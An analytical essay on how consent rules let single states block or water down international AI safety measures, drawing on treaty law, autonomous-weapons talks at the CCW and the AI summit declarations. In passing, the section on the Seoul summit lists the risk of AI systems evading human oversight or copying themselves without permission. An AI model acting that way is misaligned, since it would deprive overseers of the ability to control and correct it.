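# Holdouts and vetoes when AI safety measures need broad consent

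## How consent rules give one refuser power over everyone

A consent rule determines who must agree before a collective measure can start and whom the measure then binds. Within a country, a parliamentary majority can bind the minority it outvotes. No parliament has that power over states, so a state takes on most of its international duties by agreeing to them, and one that withholds agreement mostly remains free to act as it chooses.

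Proposals to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have to work within that system. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses a typical proposal as his main example, a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model, with the NATO members and China as signatories. Whether such a cap takes effect, how strict it is and who pays for it all depend on how many states must agree and when.

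### Four points at which a treaty may need consent

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for making treaties. Under its article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. *The ethics of state consent to international law* (Pavel, 2025) lists exceptions to the need for consent, namely decisions of the UN Security Council, customary law, and the peremptory norms from which no state may depart. None of these is an easy way to impose a new limit on AI. Custom usually takes years to form, and the United States and China can each veto a Council decision.

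Consent can matter before a treaty is drafted. The Vienna Convention has no article on opening talks, so whether they open depends on the forum's rules. If a forum works by consensus (adoption without a vote, which any participant can stop by objecting), a single member can keep a subject off the agenda. The willing states can then meet elsewhere, losing little except the refuser's presence.

Adopting the text is a separate step. Article 9 requires the consent of all the states that drew it up, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Pavel notes that negotiators typically adopt multilateral treaties by consensus anyway. Guzman (2012), a law professor who attacks the whole system of requiring states' consent in *Against Consent*, observes that negotiators often secure consent only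 by weakening the agreement. A state that will never join the treaty can therefore weaken its terms for the states that do, by withholding consent at this stage.

Once adopted, a treaty binds only the states that consent to be bound, usually by ratifying it. Pavel points out that this gives the same state several chances to refuse the same treaty. The United States helped negotiate the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court but never ratified it. One reason Pavel gives for such gaps is that the officials who negotiate a treaty and the politicians who ratify it may see the national interest differently. If the treaty allows it, a state can also consent in part by attaching a reservation that exempts it from some provisions. Under article 20, a reservation requires acceptance by all the parties if the treaty is among a small group of states and its full application by everyone is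 an essential condition of their consent.

A separate rule governs when the treaty enters into force, meaning when it becomes binding on the states that ratified it. The drafters can set any trigger, such as a number of ratifications or ratification by a list of states. If they set none, the treaty enters into force under article 24 only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound, so any one of them can block it.

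By default, an amendment to a treaty binds only the parties that accept it, and the old text still governs their relations with the others. This matters more than usual for AI because a cap on computing power goes out of date quickly. Finke notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI systems under a fixed cap, so the parties would have to revisit the number. In the scheme he recommends, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap, and the parties have five years to agree on them. If they don't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state that benefits from the cap could reject every proposed condition, and one that dislikes the cap could refuse the extension. Finke acknowledges this problem and suggests a variant in which only a designated subset of signatories has to agree.

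### Veto, holdout, free rider, spoiler, laggard

People use these words loosely for anyone who does not go along with a measure, but they describe different kinds of conduct.

- A veto is a formal right to stop a decision for everyone. Finke considers a treaty that ends only once a joint global AI project exists. If the treaty required a particular state to belong to the project, that state could keep the limits in place by staying away.
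- A holdout withholds agreement that others need, either because it objects or because it wants payment. The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 produced a declaration with 64 signatories that did not include the United States or the United Kingdom, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) records. The declaration could appear without them. A common approach to advanced AI could hardly work without the country whose models lead the field.
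- A free rider stays out and enjoys the benefits of what others do, without stopping them. An example would be a country with a few mid-sized data centres that never joins a training cap and admits no inspectors, but is safer because the United States and China keep to the cap.
- A spoiler takes part in order to make the agreement fail. Suppose a treaty relaxed its limits only after a period without AI-related incidents. Finke warns that anyone who wanted to prevent the relaxation could stage incidents, and a signatory that did so would be spoiling that part of the bargain from within.
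- A laggard is a state or firm whose safety practice is behind that of most of its peers. It need not oppose anything. *Beyond the Binary* describes how Meta released its most advanced series of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Measured against peers that publish such assessments, that is a lag.

What happens when a state rejects a training cap depends in large part on the consent rule. If the treaty needs every state to ratify it, the state is a holdout. If the treaty needs sixty ratifications and has them, the same state is a free rider. If the members agreed beforehand to be bound by a vote, it is an outvoted member and has to comply.

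It is harder to tell why a state refuses than to tell that it can block an agreement, because a state that only wants better terms can give the same reasons as one that sincerely objects. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives reasons why a leading state might sincerely refuse to work with a rival on AI safety: the cooperation could help the rival catch up, and advances in safety could turn into advances in capability.

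### What one refusal is worth

Suppose ten states consider a limit on AI training. Nine would each gain 12 units of security and money combined, and the tenth would lose 8, so the group would gain 100 overall.

Under unanimity, the limit fails unless the tenth state agrees, and it will not agree for less than 8. The most it can extract is 108, the other nine's entire gain. Any side payment between 8 and 108 leaves every state at least as well off as it would be with no limit, but these figures don't determine which payment the states will settle on. If the nine pay 8, they keep 100 between them, about 11 each. If they pay 58, the tenth state, which loses from the limit before any payment, finishes 50 ahead, nine times what each of the others keeps.

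The other nine states have reason to feign reluctance, since the limit needs their consent too. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock write that under unanimity each voter has "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)", and that voters are rewarded for being stubborn and seeming unreasonable. So a state that would gain 12 may do better by claiming that it too loses 8 and must be compensated. If five of the nine try this, the four honest states have 48 to offer and face six claims totalling 48, five of them false. If a sixth joins in, the three honest states have 36 to offer against claims of 56, and a limit worth 100 fails even though every state could have gained from it.

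In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that two rational bargainers would probably keep talking until they struck a deal, because the gain stays available until they agree, though the haggling might consume more than the deal is worth. This is less reassuring for states negotiating limits on AI. The benefit of a limit may shrink while they bargain, and a few years of delay on a fast-moving technology can amount to a refusal.

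Under a two-thirds vote, seven of the ten votes are enough to pass the limit. The nine vote for it, and the tenth bears its loss of 8 without compensation. A state no longer gains much by feigning reluctance, because the majority has two votes to spare and doesn't need any one state that demands compensation. But the same rule will also let bad measures pass. If seven states gain 1 each and three lose 20 each, the limit passes and the ten states are worse off by 53 in total. The three losers are one vote short of a blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal defeats a proposal.

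None of this holds unless the vote is binding. A two-thirds vote under article 9 only adopts a text, so the tenth state could lose that vote and then decline to ratify. The group can impose the loss on the tenth state only if that state agreed in an earlier treaty to be bound by votes.

### How the number of states matters

Even without strategic bargaining, the chance of universal agreement falls quickly as the group grows. If each state agrees with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* agree is 0.98 to the power *n*. The table shows this chance for ten states, for fifty, and for the 193 members of the United Nations.

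| States that must all agree | Chance if decisions are independent | Possible range if decisions are linked | Probability each state would need for even odds, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 80% to 98% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 36% | 0% to 98% | 98.6% |
| 193 | 2% | 0% to 98% | 99.6% |

States don't decide independently, because governments follow allies, copy neighbours and react to the same accidents. These links make states tend to agree in clusters, which raises the chance of unanimity. If every state copied one leader, the chance would be 98% whatever the size of the group. So the 2% figure is too low, probably by a lot.

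Strategic holdouts, by contrast, make unanimity less likely. The more states have agreed, the more the last signature is worth, and the more reason that state has to withhold it. In the worst case, exactly one of fifty states always holds out, and each does so equally often. Every state then agrees 98% of the time, but all fifty never agree at once. The uniform 0.98 is also too high for the states that matter most, since the United States and China are each more likely than one in fifty to refuse an AI limit. If even one indispensable state is as likely to refuse as to agree, the measure has at most a 50% chance of being adopted.

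Requiring fewer states to consent removes most of the problem. If ten states each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all ten agree 11% of the time, while at least seven agree 88% of the time.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of deciding

Unanimity may still be the right rule, because a veto protects the state that holds it. Buchanan and Tullock treat the choice of rule as a trade-off between two costs, made by an individual who must choose in advance, knowing that he will sometimes be on the losing side.

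Let *N* be the size of the group and *Nₐ* the number of members who must agree before the group acts. The choice of *Nₐ* affects two costs for each individual. External cost is the harm the individual expects from the actions of others. It falls as *Nₐ* rises and reaches zero at unanimity, since nobody approves a decision that harms them on balance. The cost of reaching a decision rises with *Nₐ*, slowly at first because a coalition can replace a member who demands too much. Close to unanimity no replacements are left, so strategic bargaining becomes worthwhile and the cost climbs steeply. The best rule for the individual requires agreement from a fraction *K/N* of the group, where *K* is the value of *Nₐ* at which the sum of the two costs is lowest.

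Relaxing a unanimity requirement even slightly therefore makes consent much easier to obtain. For example, if a zoning rule lets 20% of nearby property owners block a change of use, the applicant needs the explicit or tacit consent of only the remaining 80%.

The best fraction to require also depends on what is being decided. If a collective decision could take away someone's property, external cost stays high until almost everyone must agree, and a rational person may prefer no collective power at all to power controlled by a bare majority. A government that sees its future security as depending on AI would reason the same way about a vote on its data centres.

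Buchanan and Tullock conclude in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a rational individual would always want unanimous consent if deciding cost nothing. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that vulnerability to the authority of others seems inescapable and that a universal right of consent is impossible. Buchanan and Tullock concede that unanimity gives full protection only if it covers every decision, "public and private". It does not cover every decision between states. A government can refuse a treaty that would restrict a rival's AI training, but it cannot veto the training itself. Pavel makes a version of this point against the idea that consent protects sovereignty, arguing that a state's unlimited freedom to act is poor protection when every other state has the same freedom. For AI, then, the external cost under unanimity is not zero, because it includes whatever harm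 the refusers' own systems may do.

### Guzman's consent problem

Guzman criticises international law as a whole on the same grounds. An agreement changes both the total benefit to the group and each state's share, but states decide whether to consent based on their own share. The law therefore favours what economists call Pareto improvements, changes that leave nobody worse off, and blocks many Kaldor-Hicks improvements, changes in which the winners gain more than the losers lose. The ten-state limit is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement as it stands, and becomes a Pareto improvement only if the tenth state receives at least 8. Guzman argues that the consent requirement creates a strong bias towards the status quo.

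Side payments are the usual way to overcome a holdout. Guzman's main example is intellectual property. Developing countries long refused stronger protection because they benefited from easy access to inventions, and the stalemate ended only when negotiators added the subject to the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). On one reading, developing countries accepted stronger protection in exchange for trade concessions. In a footnote, Guzman allows that they may instead have ended up worse off, because the WTO was about to replace the old trading system and refusers had to accept the package or lose their place in world trade. The distinction also matters for AI. Proponents of a limit can win consent by improving the offer or extract it by making refusal more painful, and no one can tell which from the signature alone.

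Payments get harder to arrange as the number of parties grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original trade agreement after the Second World War. The WTO began in 1995 with 128 members and had 153 when Guzman wrote. By then, its Doha Round had run for a decade without a deal.

Guzman recognises that requiring consent has benefits. States are more likely to follow rules they have accepted, those rules have a better claim to legitimacy, and the requirement screens out rules that would do more harm than good. (Defenders of consent add a moral argument based on the equality of states.) He thinks these benefits are overrated, and would have states give more weight to soft law, the non-binding norms that international organisations and tribunals produce.

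States that want a measure can usually adopt it among themselves, though, so Guzman's central claim is too broad. He argues that because any state can object, only changes that benefit every affected state can pass. Yet in his own example, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, 156 states joined without the United States, and he calls the result a remarkable success. The need for consent protects the status quo most strongly when a measure is worth little without the refuser.

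### When one outsider ruins a measure

Eradicating smallpox required every country's cooperation. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an article in the magazine Resources, explains that success depended on the weakest link: the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and one country that let the virus circulate could have undone the others' work. By contrast, if a small emitter stays out of a climate agreement, the other countries' cuts still reduce total greenhouse gas emissions, and the outsider free-rides on a somewhat smaller benefit.

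An incomplete agreement may be worth having even when a single actor can cause the whole harm. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. If nine stop, it falls to 5%. That reduction disappears if the tenth was certain to cause a catastrophe, and it shrinks if chips, money and researchers move from the nine to the tenth and make its projects more dangerous.

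Requiring everyone's cooperation can also encourage it. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* considers a threshold beyond which catastrophe follows, where several large emitters must each cut emissions to avoid crossing it. A large emitter that trusts the others to cut then has a selfish reason to cut too, because its refusal would cause a catastrophe that harms it as well. If the threshold's location is uncertain, however, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not contributing, and the experiments that the article cites found that cooperation became unlikely. Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system becomes catastrophic, so negotiators of AI safety measures cannot count on this incentive.

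People disagree about which description fits advanced AI, partly because they have different harms in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several regions, warns that misuse or malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world. One outsider could be enough to cause such harm, for example through an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control. Job losses, which Finke also lists among the risks that signatories might want to reduce, fall more heavily on the countries that deploy the systems, so an incomplete agreement to limit them keeps much of its value.

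People also disagree about how many outsiders could build a dangerous system. Those who expect frontier training to keep needing enormous data centres think few states could, and worry little about the rest. But Finke's figures suggest that a lagging state with enough chips could soon train at the level of the cap, since the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. He would let signatories withdraw at four months' notice largely because such an outsider might appear. If none could, he would recommend having no withdrawal clause. An outsider can therefore make an agreement easier to leave before it has trained anything, and the stability of the coalition may depend on penalties such as trade restrictions.

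The harm an outsider does also depends on the purpose of the limit. If the aim is to buy time for safety research, an outsider three years behind still leaves the signatories up to three years. If the aim is to stop anyone from ever building a certain kind of system, the same outsider eventually defeats it. Finke puts the gap between the United States and China at about seven months, which is too short for either country's refusal to be harmless under either aim. Refusal by most other states today would probably reduce the benefit of a training cap without destroying it. That holds only while dangerous systems remain expensive to build, and each improvement in algorithms lowers the computing power an outsider would need.

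## Consensus talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons its parties consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate, such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia, China and Israel, decide by consensus. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. They have agreed on principles, reports and further meetings, but have never opened negotiations on a binding limit.

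### From expert meetings to a draft

In 2013 the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A review conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which also worked by consensus.

The main division was plain by 2018. Human Rights Watch, in *Majority call for a new ban treaty* (2018), reported that 88 states attended that summer's meeting and that a clear majority wanted to start negotiating a treaty in 2019. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States were willing to keep talking but opposed work on a treaty or any other new measure. That ruled out even the non-binding political declaration that France and Germany had suggested. (Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign for a ban, so its accounts come from one side of the dispute.)

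In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, they give international law precedence over any weapons system and hold humans responsible for its use at all times. Opponents of a treaty could easily accept them, since they mostly restate duties those opponents already acknowledged.

The review conference of December 2021 was the next chance to open negotiations. By then 40 countries had called for new law. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for stopping the majority. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which few countries supported. The parties settled on ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures".

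In 2023 the parties gave the expert group a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. Russia meanwhile found a way to obstruct meetings before they turned to weapons, because a formal meeting needs rules of procedure, which the parties also confirm by consensus. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, recounts that Russia would confirm the rules that November only if the others restricted the participation of observers, so the parties met informally for all three days. Their 2025 annual meeting, held in a shortened format that delegations had accepted beforehand, lasted 31 minutes according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. They skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

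The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, after Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The list of what they removed, in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), is long:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- all international law other than international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in armed conflict
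- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The report kept a description of the weapons, a statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But the cuts matter, because a rule that doesn't cover design applies only once a state has built the weapon, and without traceability it is harder to establish why a system fired. Russia and the United States obtained these changes without promising to join any treaty that might result.

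### The November 2026 review conference

Review conferences take place every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. They wanted the parties to agree a treaty within a year, according to РБК-Украина's *Россия не сняла возражений*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's coverage. Support had grown a good deal since 2021. In September, 70 parties, a majority, had said they were ready to negotiate, and by the conference about 100 countries backed binding rules.

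Russia again began with procedural objections, which forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, written before the final deal and carried by the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Russia objected on the Monday to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. It also reports that on the Thursday Russia demanded edits to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. An aggregator alone is weak evidence, but the objection to observers matches what Russia did in 2024.

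Besides taking time from the talks on autonomy, procedural disputes kept the parties from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted the missed review, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Antena 3's Romanian report *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites diplomats who told The Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately and had not acted in good faith, whereas the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept. If this account is right, Russia was close to being a spoiler and the United States was a holdout. Both countries still opposed binding rules, as did Israel. Washington proposed a five-year timetable and said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week, but it would not commit to a treaty on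 the subject.

The Guardian's coverage also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as opposing new binding law and favouring a voluntary agreement. Their opposition seems to have been softer, because the same coverage includes European and NATO states, along with China, Iran and Ukraine, among those that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. France reportedly sought a compromise mixing binding and non-binding provisions.

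The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties replaced it with "elaborate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

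| | What the seven states and their supporters sought | What the conference adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate an instrument | "Elaborate" an instrument, by consensus |
| Time allowed | One year | Two years, to 2028 |
| Legal force | Binding | Undecided; the expert group will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol |

By refusing, states therefore gained an extra year and postponed the question of legal force. The postponement probably matters more, because it gives a state one more point at which it can refuse. A state can also trade one objection against another, for instance by accepting stricter wording if the document stays voluntary. The majority gave the refusers changes in wording in return for their consent, but no money or market access.

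The new mandate gave the majority some of what it wanted. It covers the instrument itself and sets a date, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument. Nakamitsu pointed out that a binding result remains possible. Two years is also much closer to the one year that the proposers wanted than to Washington's five. A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". But the date puts little pressure on a state that is content to have no instrument, which gains from every year it can develop the weapons freely.

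### The refusers' reasons

Russia's main argument is that existing law suffices. In a paper to the CCW parties, the Russian Federation (2024) argued that problems with conventional weapons can be solved only by carrying out the convention's present provisions in good faith and by settling conflicts through political and diplomatic means. Some delegations in Geneva made a similar argument from humanitarian law, which already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. On this view, a commander who releases a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already breaking the law.

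More than 100 states answered that autonomous weapons raise new problems. One, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet, may not behave predictably. A commander could then cause an unlawful attack without having chosen its target, and it would be hard to say who was responsible.

The argument from existing law also depends on states agreeing about what the law requires, and they don't. The expert group spent part of 2025 on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Britain, Germany, Brazil and others supported. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia objected that the phrase was subjective and open to different readings. The United States objected that it was a new term and that humanitarian law did not require it.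 These are fair legal points, but they show that when these governments call existing law sufficient, they mean law without the specific duty of human control that the majority wants.

A second argument is that the weapons may do some good. The opponents in 2018 wanted to explore the possible "benefits" of autonomy, and the United States has argued that more accurate targeting could spare civilians. If so, a broad ban would lead to more civilian deaths. This objection applies much less to a ban on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. The proposals before the CCW would prohibit some systems and regulate others.

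The United States also defends voluntary rules on their merits. At the end of the 2021 conference, its delegation said that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible conduct. Governments can usually agree on such a text faster than on a treaty, and can revise it more easily as the technology changes. The majority objects that no government would be obliged to follow it.

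Military interest is a simpler explanation, and it doesn't exclude the others. The refusers are among the states furthest ahead in building these weapons.

The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) also called the CCW expert group "the best forum" for military AI. Any state would prefer a forum where it has a veto. Another, better reason to stay in the CCW is that its members include the states that build the weapons. A treaty without them might leave the main arsenals untouched.

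### Votes that nobody can veto

A majority in the UN General Assembly can pass a resolution over any objection, and the Assembly has also created bodies on civilian AI this way, but such resolutions do not oblige states to limit their weapons. The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee (the First Committee) and then in plenary.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Plenary: for, against, abstaining |
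|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | In the three previous years this vote came in December |

The committee vote counts for the first three years come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots (2025). The first two plenary counts come from Human Rights Watch (2024), and the third comes from the UN's record of the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the October 2026 vote and names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

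Support for the resolutions barely changed over the four years, while the Assembly asked for more. The first resolution led to a report by the Secretary-General, and the second to consultations in New York open to all UN members. In 2025 the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation", and in 2026 it called for the negotiations themselves. Russia opposed the first resolution, saying it undermined the CCW. The United States voted for the first resolution but against the latest.

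The 163 to 5 vote for the 2026 resolution overstates support for a binding treaty, which is closer to the figure of about 100 states. The resolution called for negotiating an instrument, which need not be binding, and none of the six other military powers that resisted binding law in Geneva voted against it.

The UN General Assembly could go further and adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Within days its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The three objectors could still decline to ratify the treaty, but they could not block its adoption.

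Article 8 of the CCW offers a way out of the consensus talks. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in August that a majority of the parties, at least 65, can trigger a conference to negotiate a new protocol, with all states invited. By September, 70 parties had declared themselves ready, which was enough. But the conference might still have needed consensus to adopt a protocol, because article 8 says new protocols are adopted in the same manner as the original convention, and opponents could read that as requiring consensus.

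### Leaving the forum: landmines and cluster munitions

Twice before, states that failed to get a ban through the CCW made a treaty elsewhere. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban antipersonnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on or near them. Five months later Canada invited willing governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Delegates at the final negotiations in Oslo could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of several years. The other states refused, and the United States did not join. Under a consensus rule, they would have had to choose between a weaker treaty and no treaty.

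The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, followed a similar course. When the CCW's 2006 review conference would not agree to negotiate one, Norway opened separate talks in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin fifteen months later. The United States and other states outside the treaty then promoted a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed some of these weapons. But the consensus rule does not always help the military powers. In 2011 about fifty states, many of them members of the new treaty, used it to block the protocol and protect the stricter standard.

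The Guardian reported that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in thirty years. This is true of restrictions on the use of a weapon, but in 2003 the parties adopted a protocol that requires clearing explosives left behind after a war, without making armies give up any weapon.

Campaigners want states to negotiate outside the consensus forum, as they have before. Human Rights Watch argued for this at length in *An Agenda for Action* (2022). After the 2021 conference, a campaigner told Stern that willing states could agree first and then put pressure on the rest, and that this had largely worked with antipersonnel mines.

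Countries outside the mine ban treaty have a mixed record. Legal trade in antipersonnel mines has almost ceased, and most of the countries that once made them have stopped. The United States hardly used such mines after 1991, and in 2014 it limited their use to the Korean peninsula. The treaty does not explain all of this restraint, since the United States had already suspended exports in 1992. But the Trump administration lifted the limit in 2020, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine. Russia, which is also outside the treaty, has laid huge numbers of mines there since its full-scale invasion.

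The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing the political climate and weak orders. The treaty banning them, which the United States had rejected, may have affected the company through its foreign customers. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. None of these three countries belongs to the treaty. Stigma appears to have restrained countries outside the treaty mainly when they had little need for the weapon.

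The war has also led some members of the treaties to withdraw or suspend their obligations. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use against them. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, which has no provision for doing so.

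More than 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, so these departures haven't destroyed it. But they support the argument that a ban without the main military powers is fragile, especially for those powers' neighbours. The collapse of the trade in mines is evidence against the stronger claim that such a ban changes nothing. So is the effort that Russia and the United States put into the wording of an instrument they could decline to join. One likely reason for that effort is that a text adopted by consensus could serve as evidence of what existing law already requires of everyone.

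Autonomous weapons would be harder to control through a treaty negotiated outside the consensus talks than landmines were. Mines are cheap and old, and an army can do much of their work by other means. A drone that picks its own targets keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and a state at war would be reluctant to give up that advantage. Compliance would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count a stockpile of mines and watch its destruction, but whether a drone needs a person's approval before it fires can depend on its software, which its owner can change overnight.

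## Refusals to sign AI declarations and the United Nations' use of votes

Governments discussing civilian AI have mostly worked under looser rules than the parties to the CCW. Each of the four AI summits held since 2023 produced declarations that governments could endorse or ignore. The declarations were not legally binding, and no government could block one by refusing to endorse it. The UN General Assembly has also set up two standing bodies on AI, and the Council of Europe has opened an AI treaty for signature.

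### Four summits

| Summit | Endorsers | United States, Britain, China | Wording on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | United States and Britain | None |
| Seoul, May 2024, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | United States and Britain | "severe risks", with examples |
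| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | China | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, soon 91 | All three | "potential security aspects" |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental, that could come from the most capable models. Six months later, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers in Seoul named more specific risks, including AI systems that could help build chemical or biological weapons and systems that could evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. AI companies made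 separate pledges in Seoul. China joined neither of the governments' Seoul texts.

The Paris declaration contained no thresholds. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories commended the earlier summits' work on safety and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". Most of the text concerned access to AI, jobs and energy. Counts of the Paris signatories vary, and the 64 given earlier is the highest. The New Delhi declaration, as reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026), is even milder. Its endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and called a better understanding of security "important".

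The declarations with the most signatories therefore have the weakest language on severe risks. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, does not think this is a coincidence. She told AFP that wide endorsement, especially by the United States, showed that the New Delhi agenda was "AI-industry approved" (*Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). According to the same report, India delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures.

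But five texts are not much evidence, and the two from Seoul don't fit the pattern, since the larger group of ministers was more specific than the smaller group of leaders. The hosts also chose different subjects. Britain limited its summit to 100 people from 30 countries and devoted it to safety. France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to discuss adopting AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A summit about adoption and development interests more governments and gives them less reason to discuss catastrophes, even if nobody bargains to remove the warnings. Some observers welcomed the new subject, including the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, whose *The Paris AI Summit* approved of the move from existential threats to sustainability, human rights and the future of work.

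### Two refusals in Paris

The Law Gazette noted that the United States gave no formal reason for refusing to sign in Paris. The best guide to its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech there. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* quotes him arguing that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. He also said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening screws" on its technology companies. CSIS reports that the Americans also disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

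Britain's stated complaint was nearly the opposite. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. A British source quoted by PYMNTS said Britain had been unable to amend particular wording.

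Not everyone believed the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following Washington, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain made its explanation less convincing a year later by endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on global governance and hardly covers national security. By then the United States had also decided to sign.

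Had the Paris summit required consensus, Britain could have demanded more on security and the United States less on governance, and the signatories might have ended up with nothing. Both countries instead refused to sign, so the declaration lacked the support of the United States, where most frontier developers are based, but it required so little that the practical loss was small.

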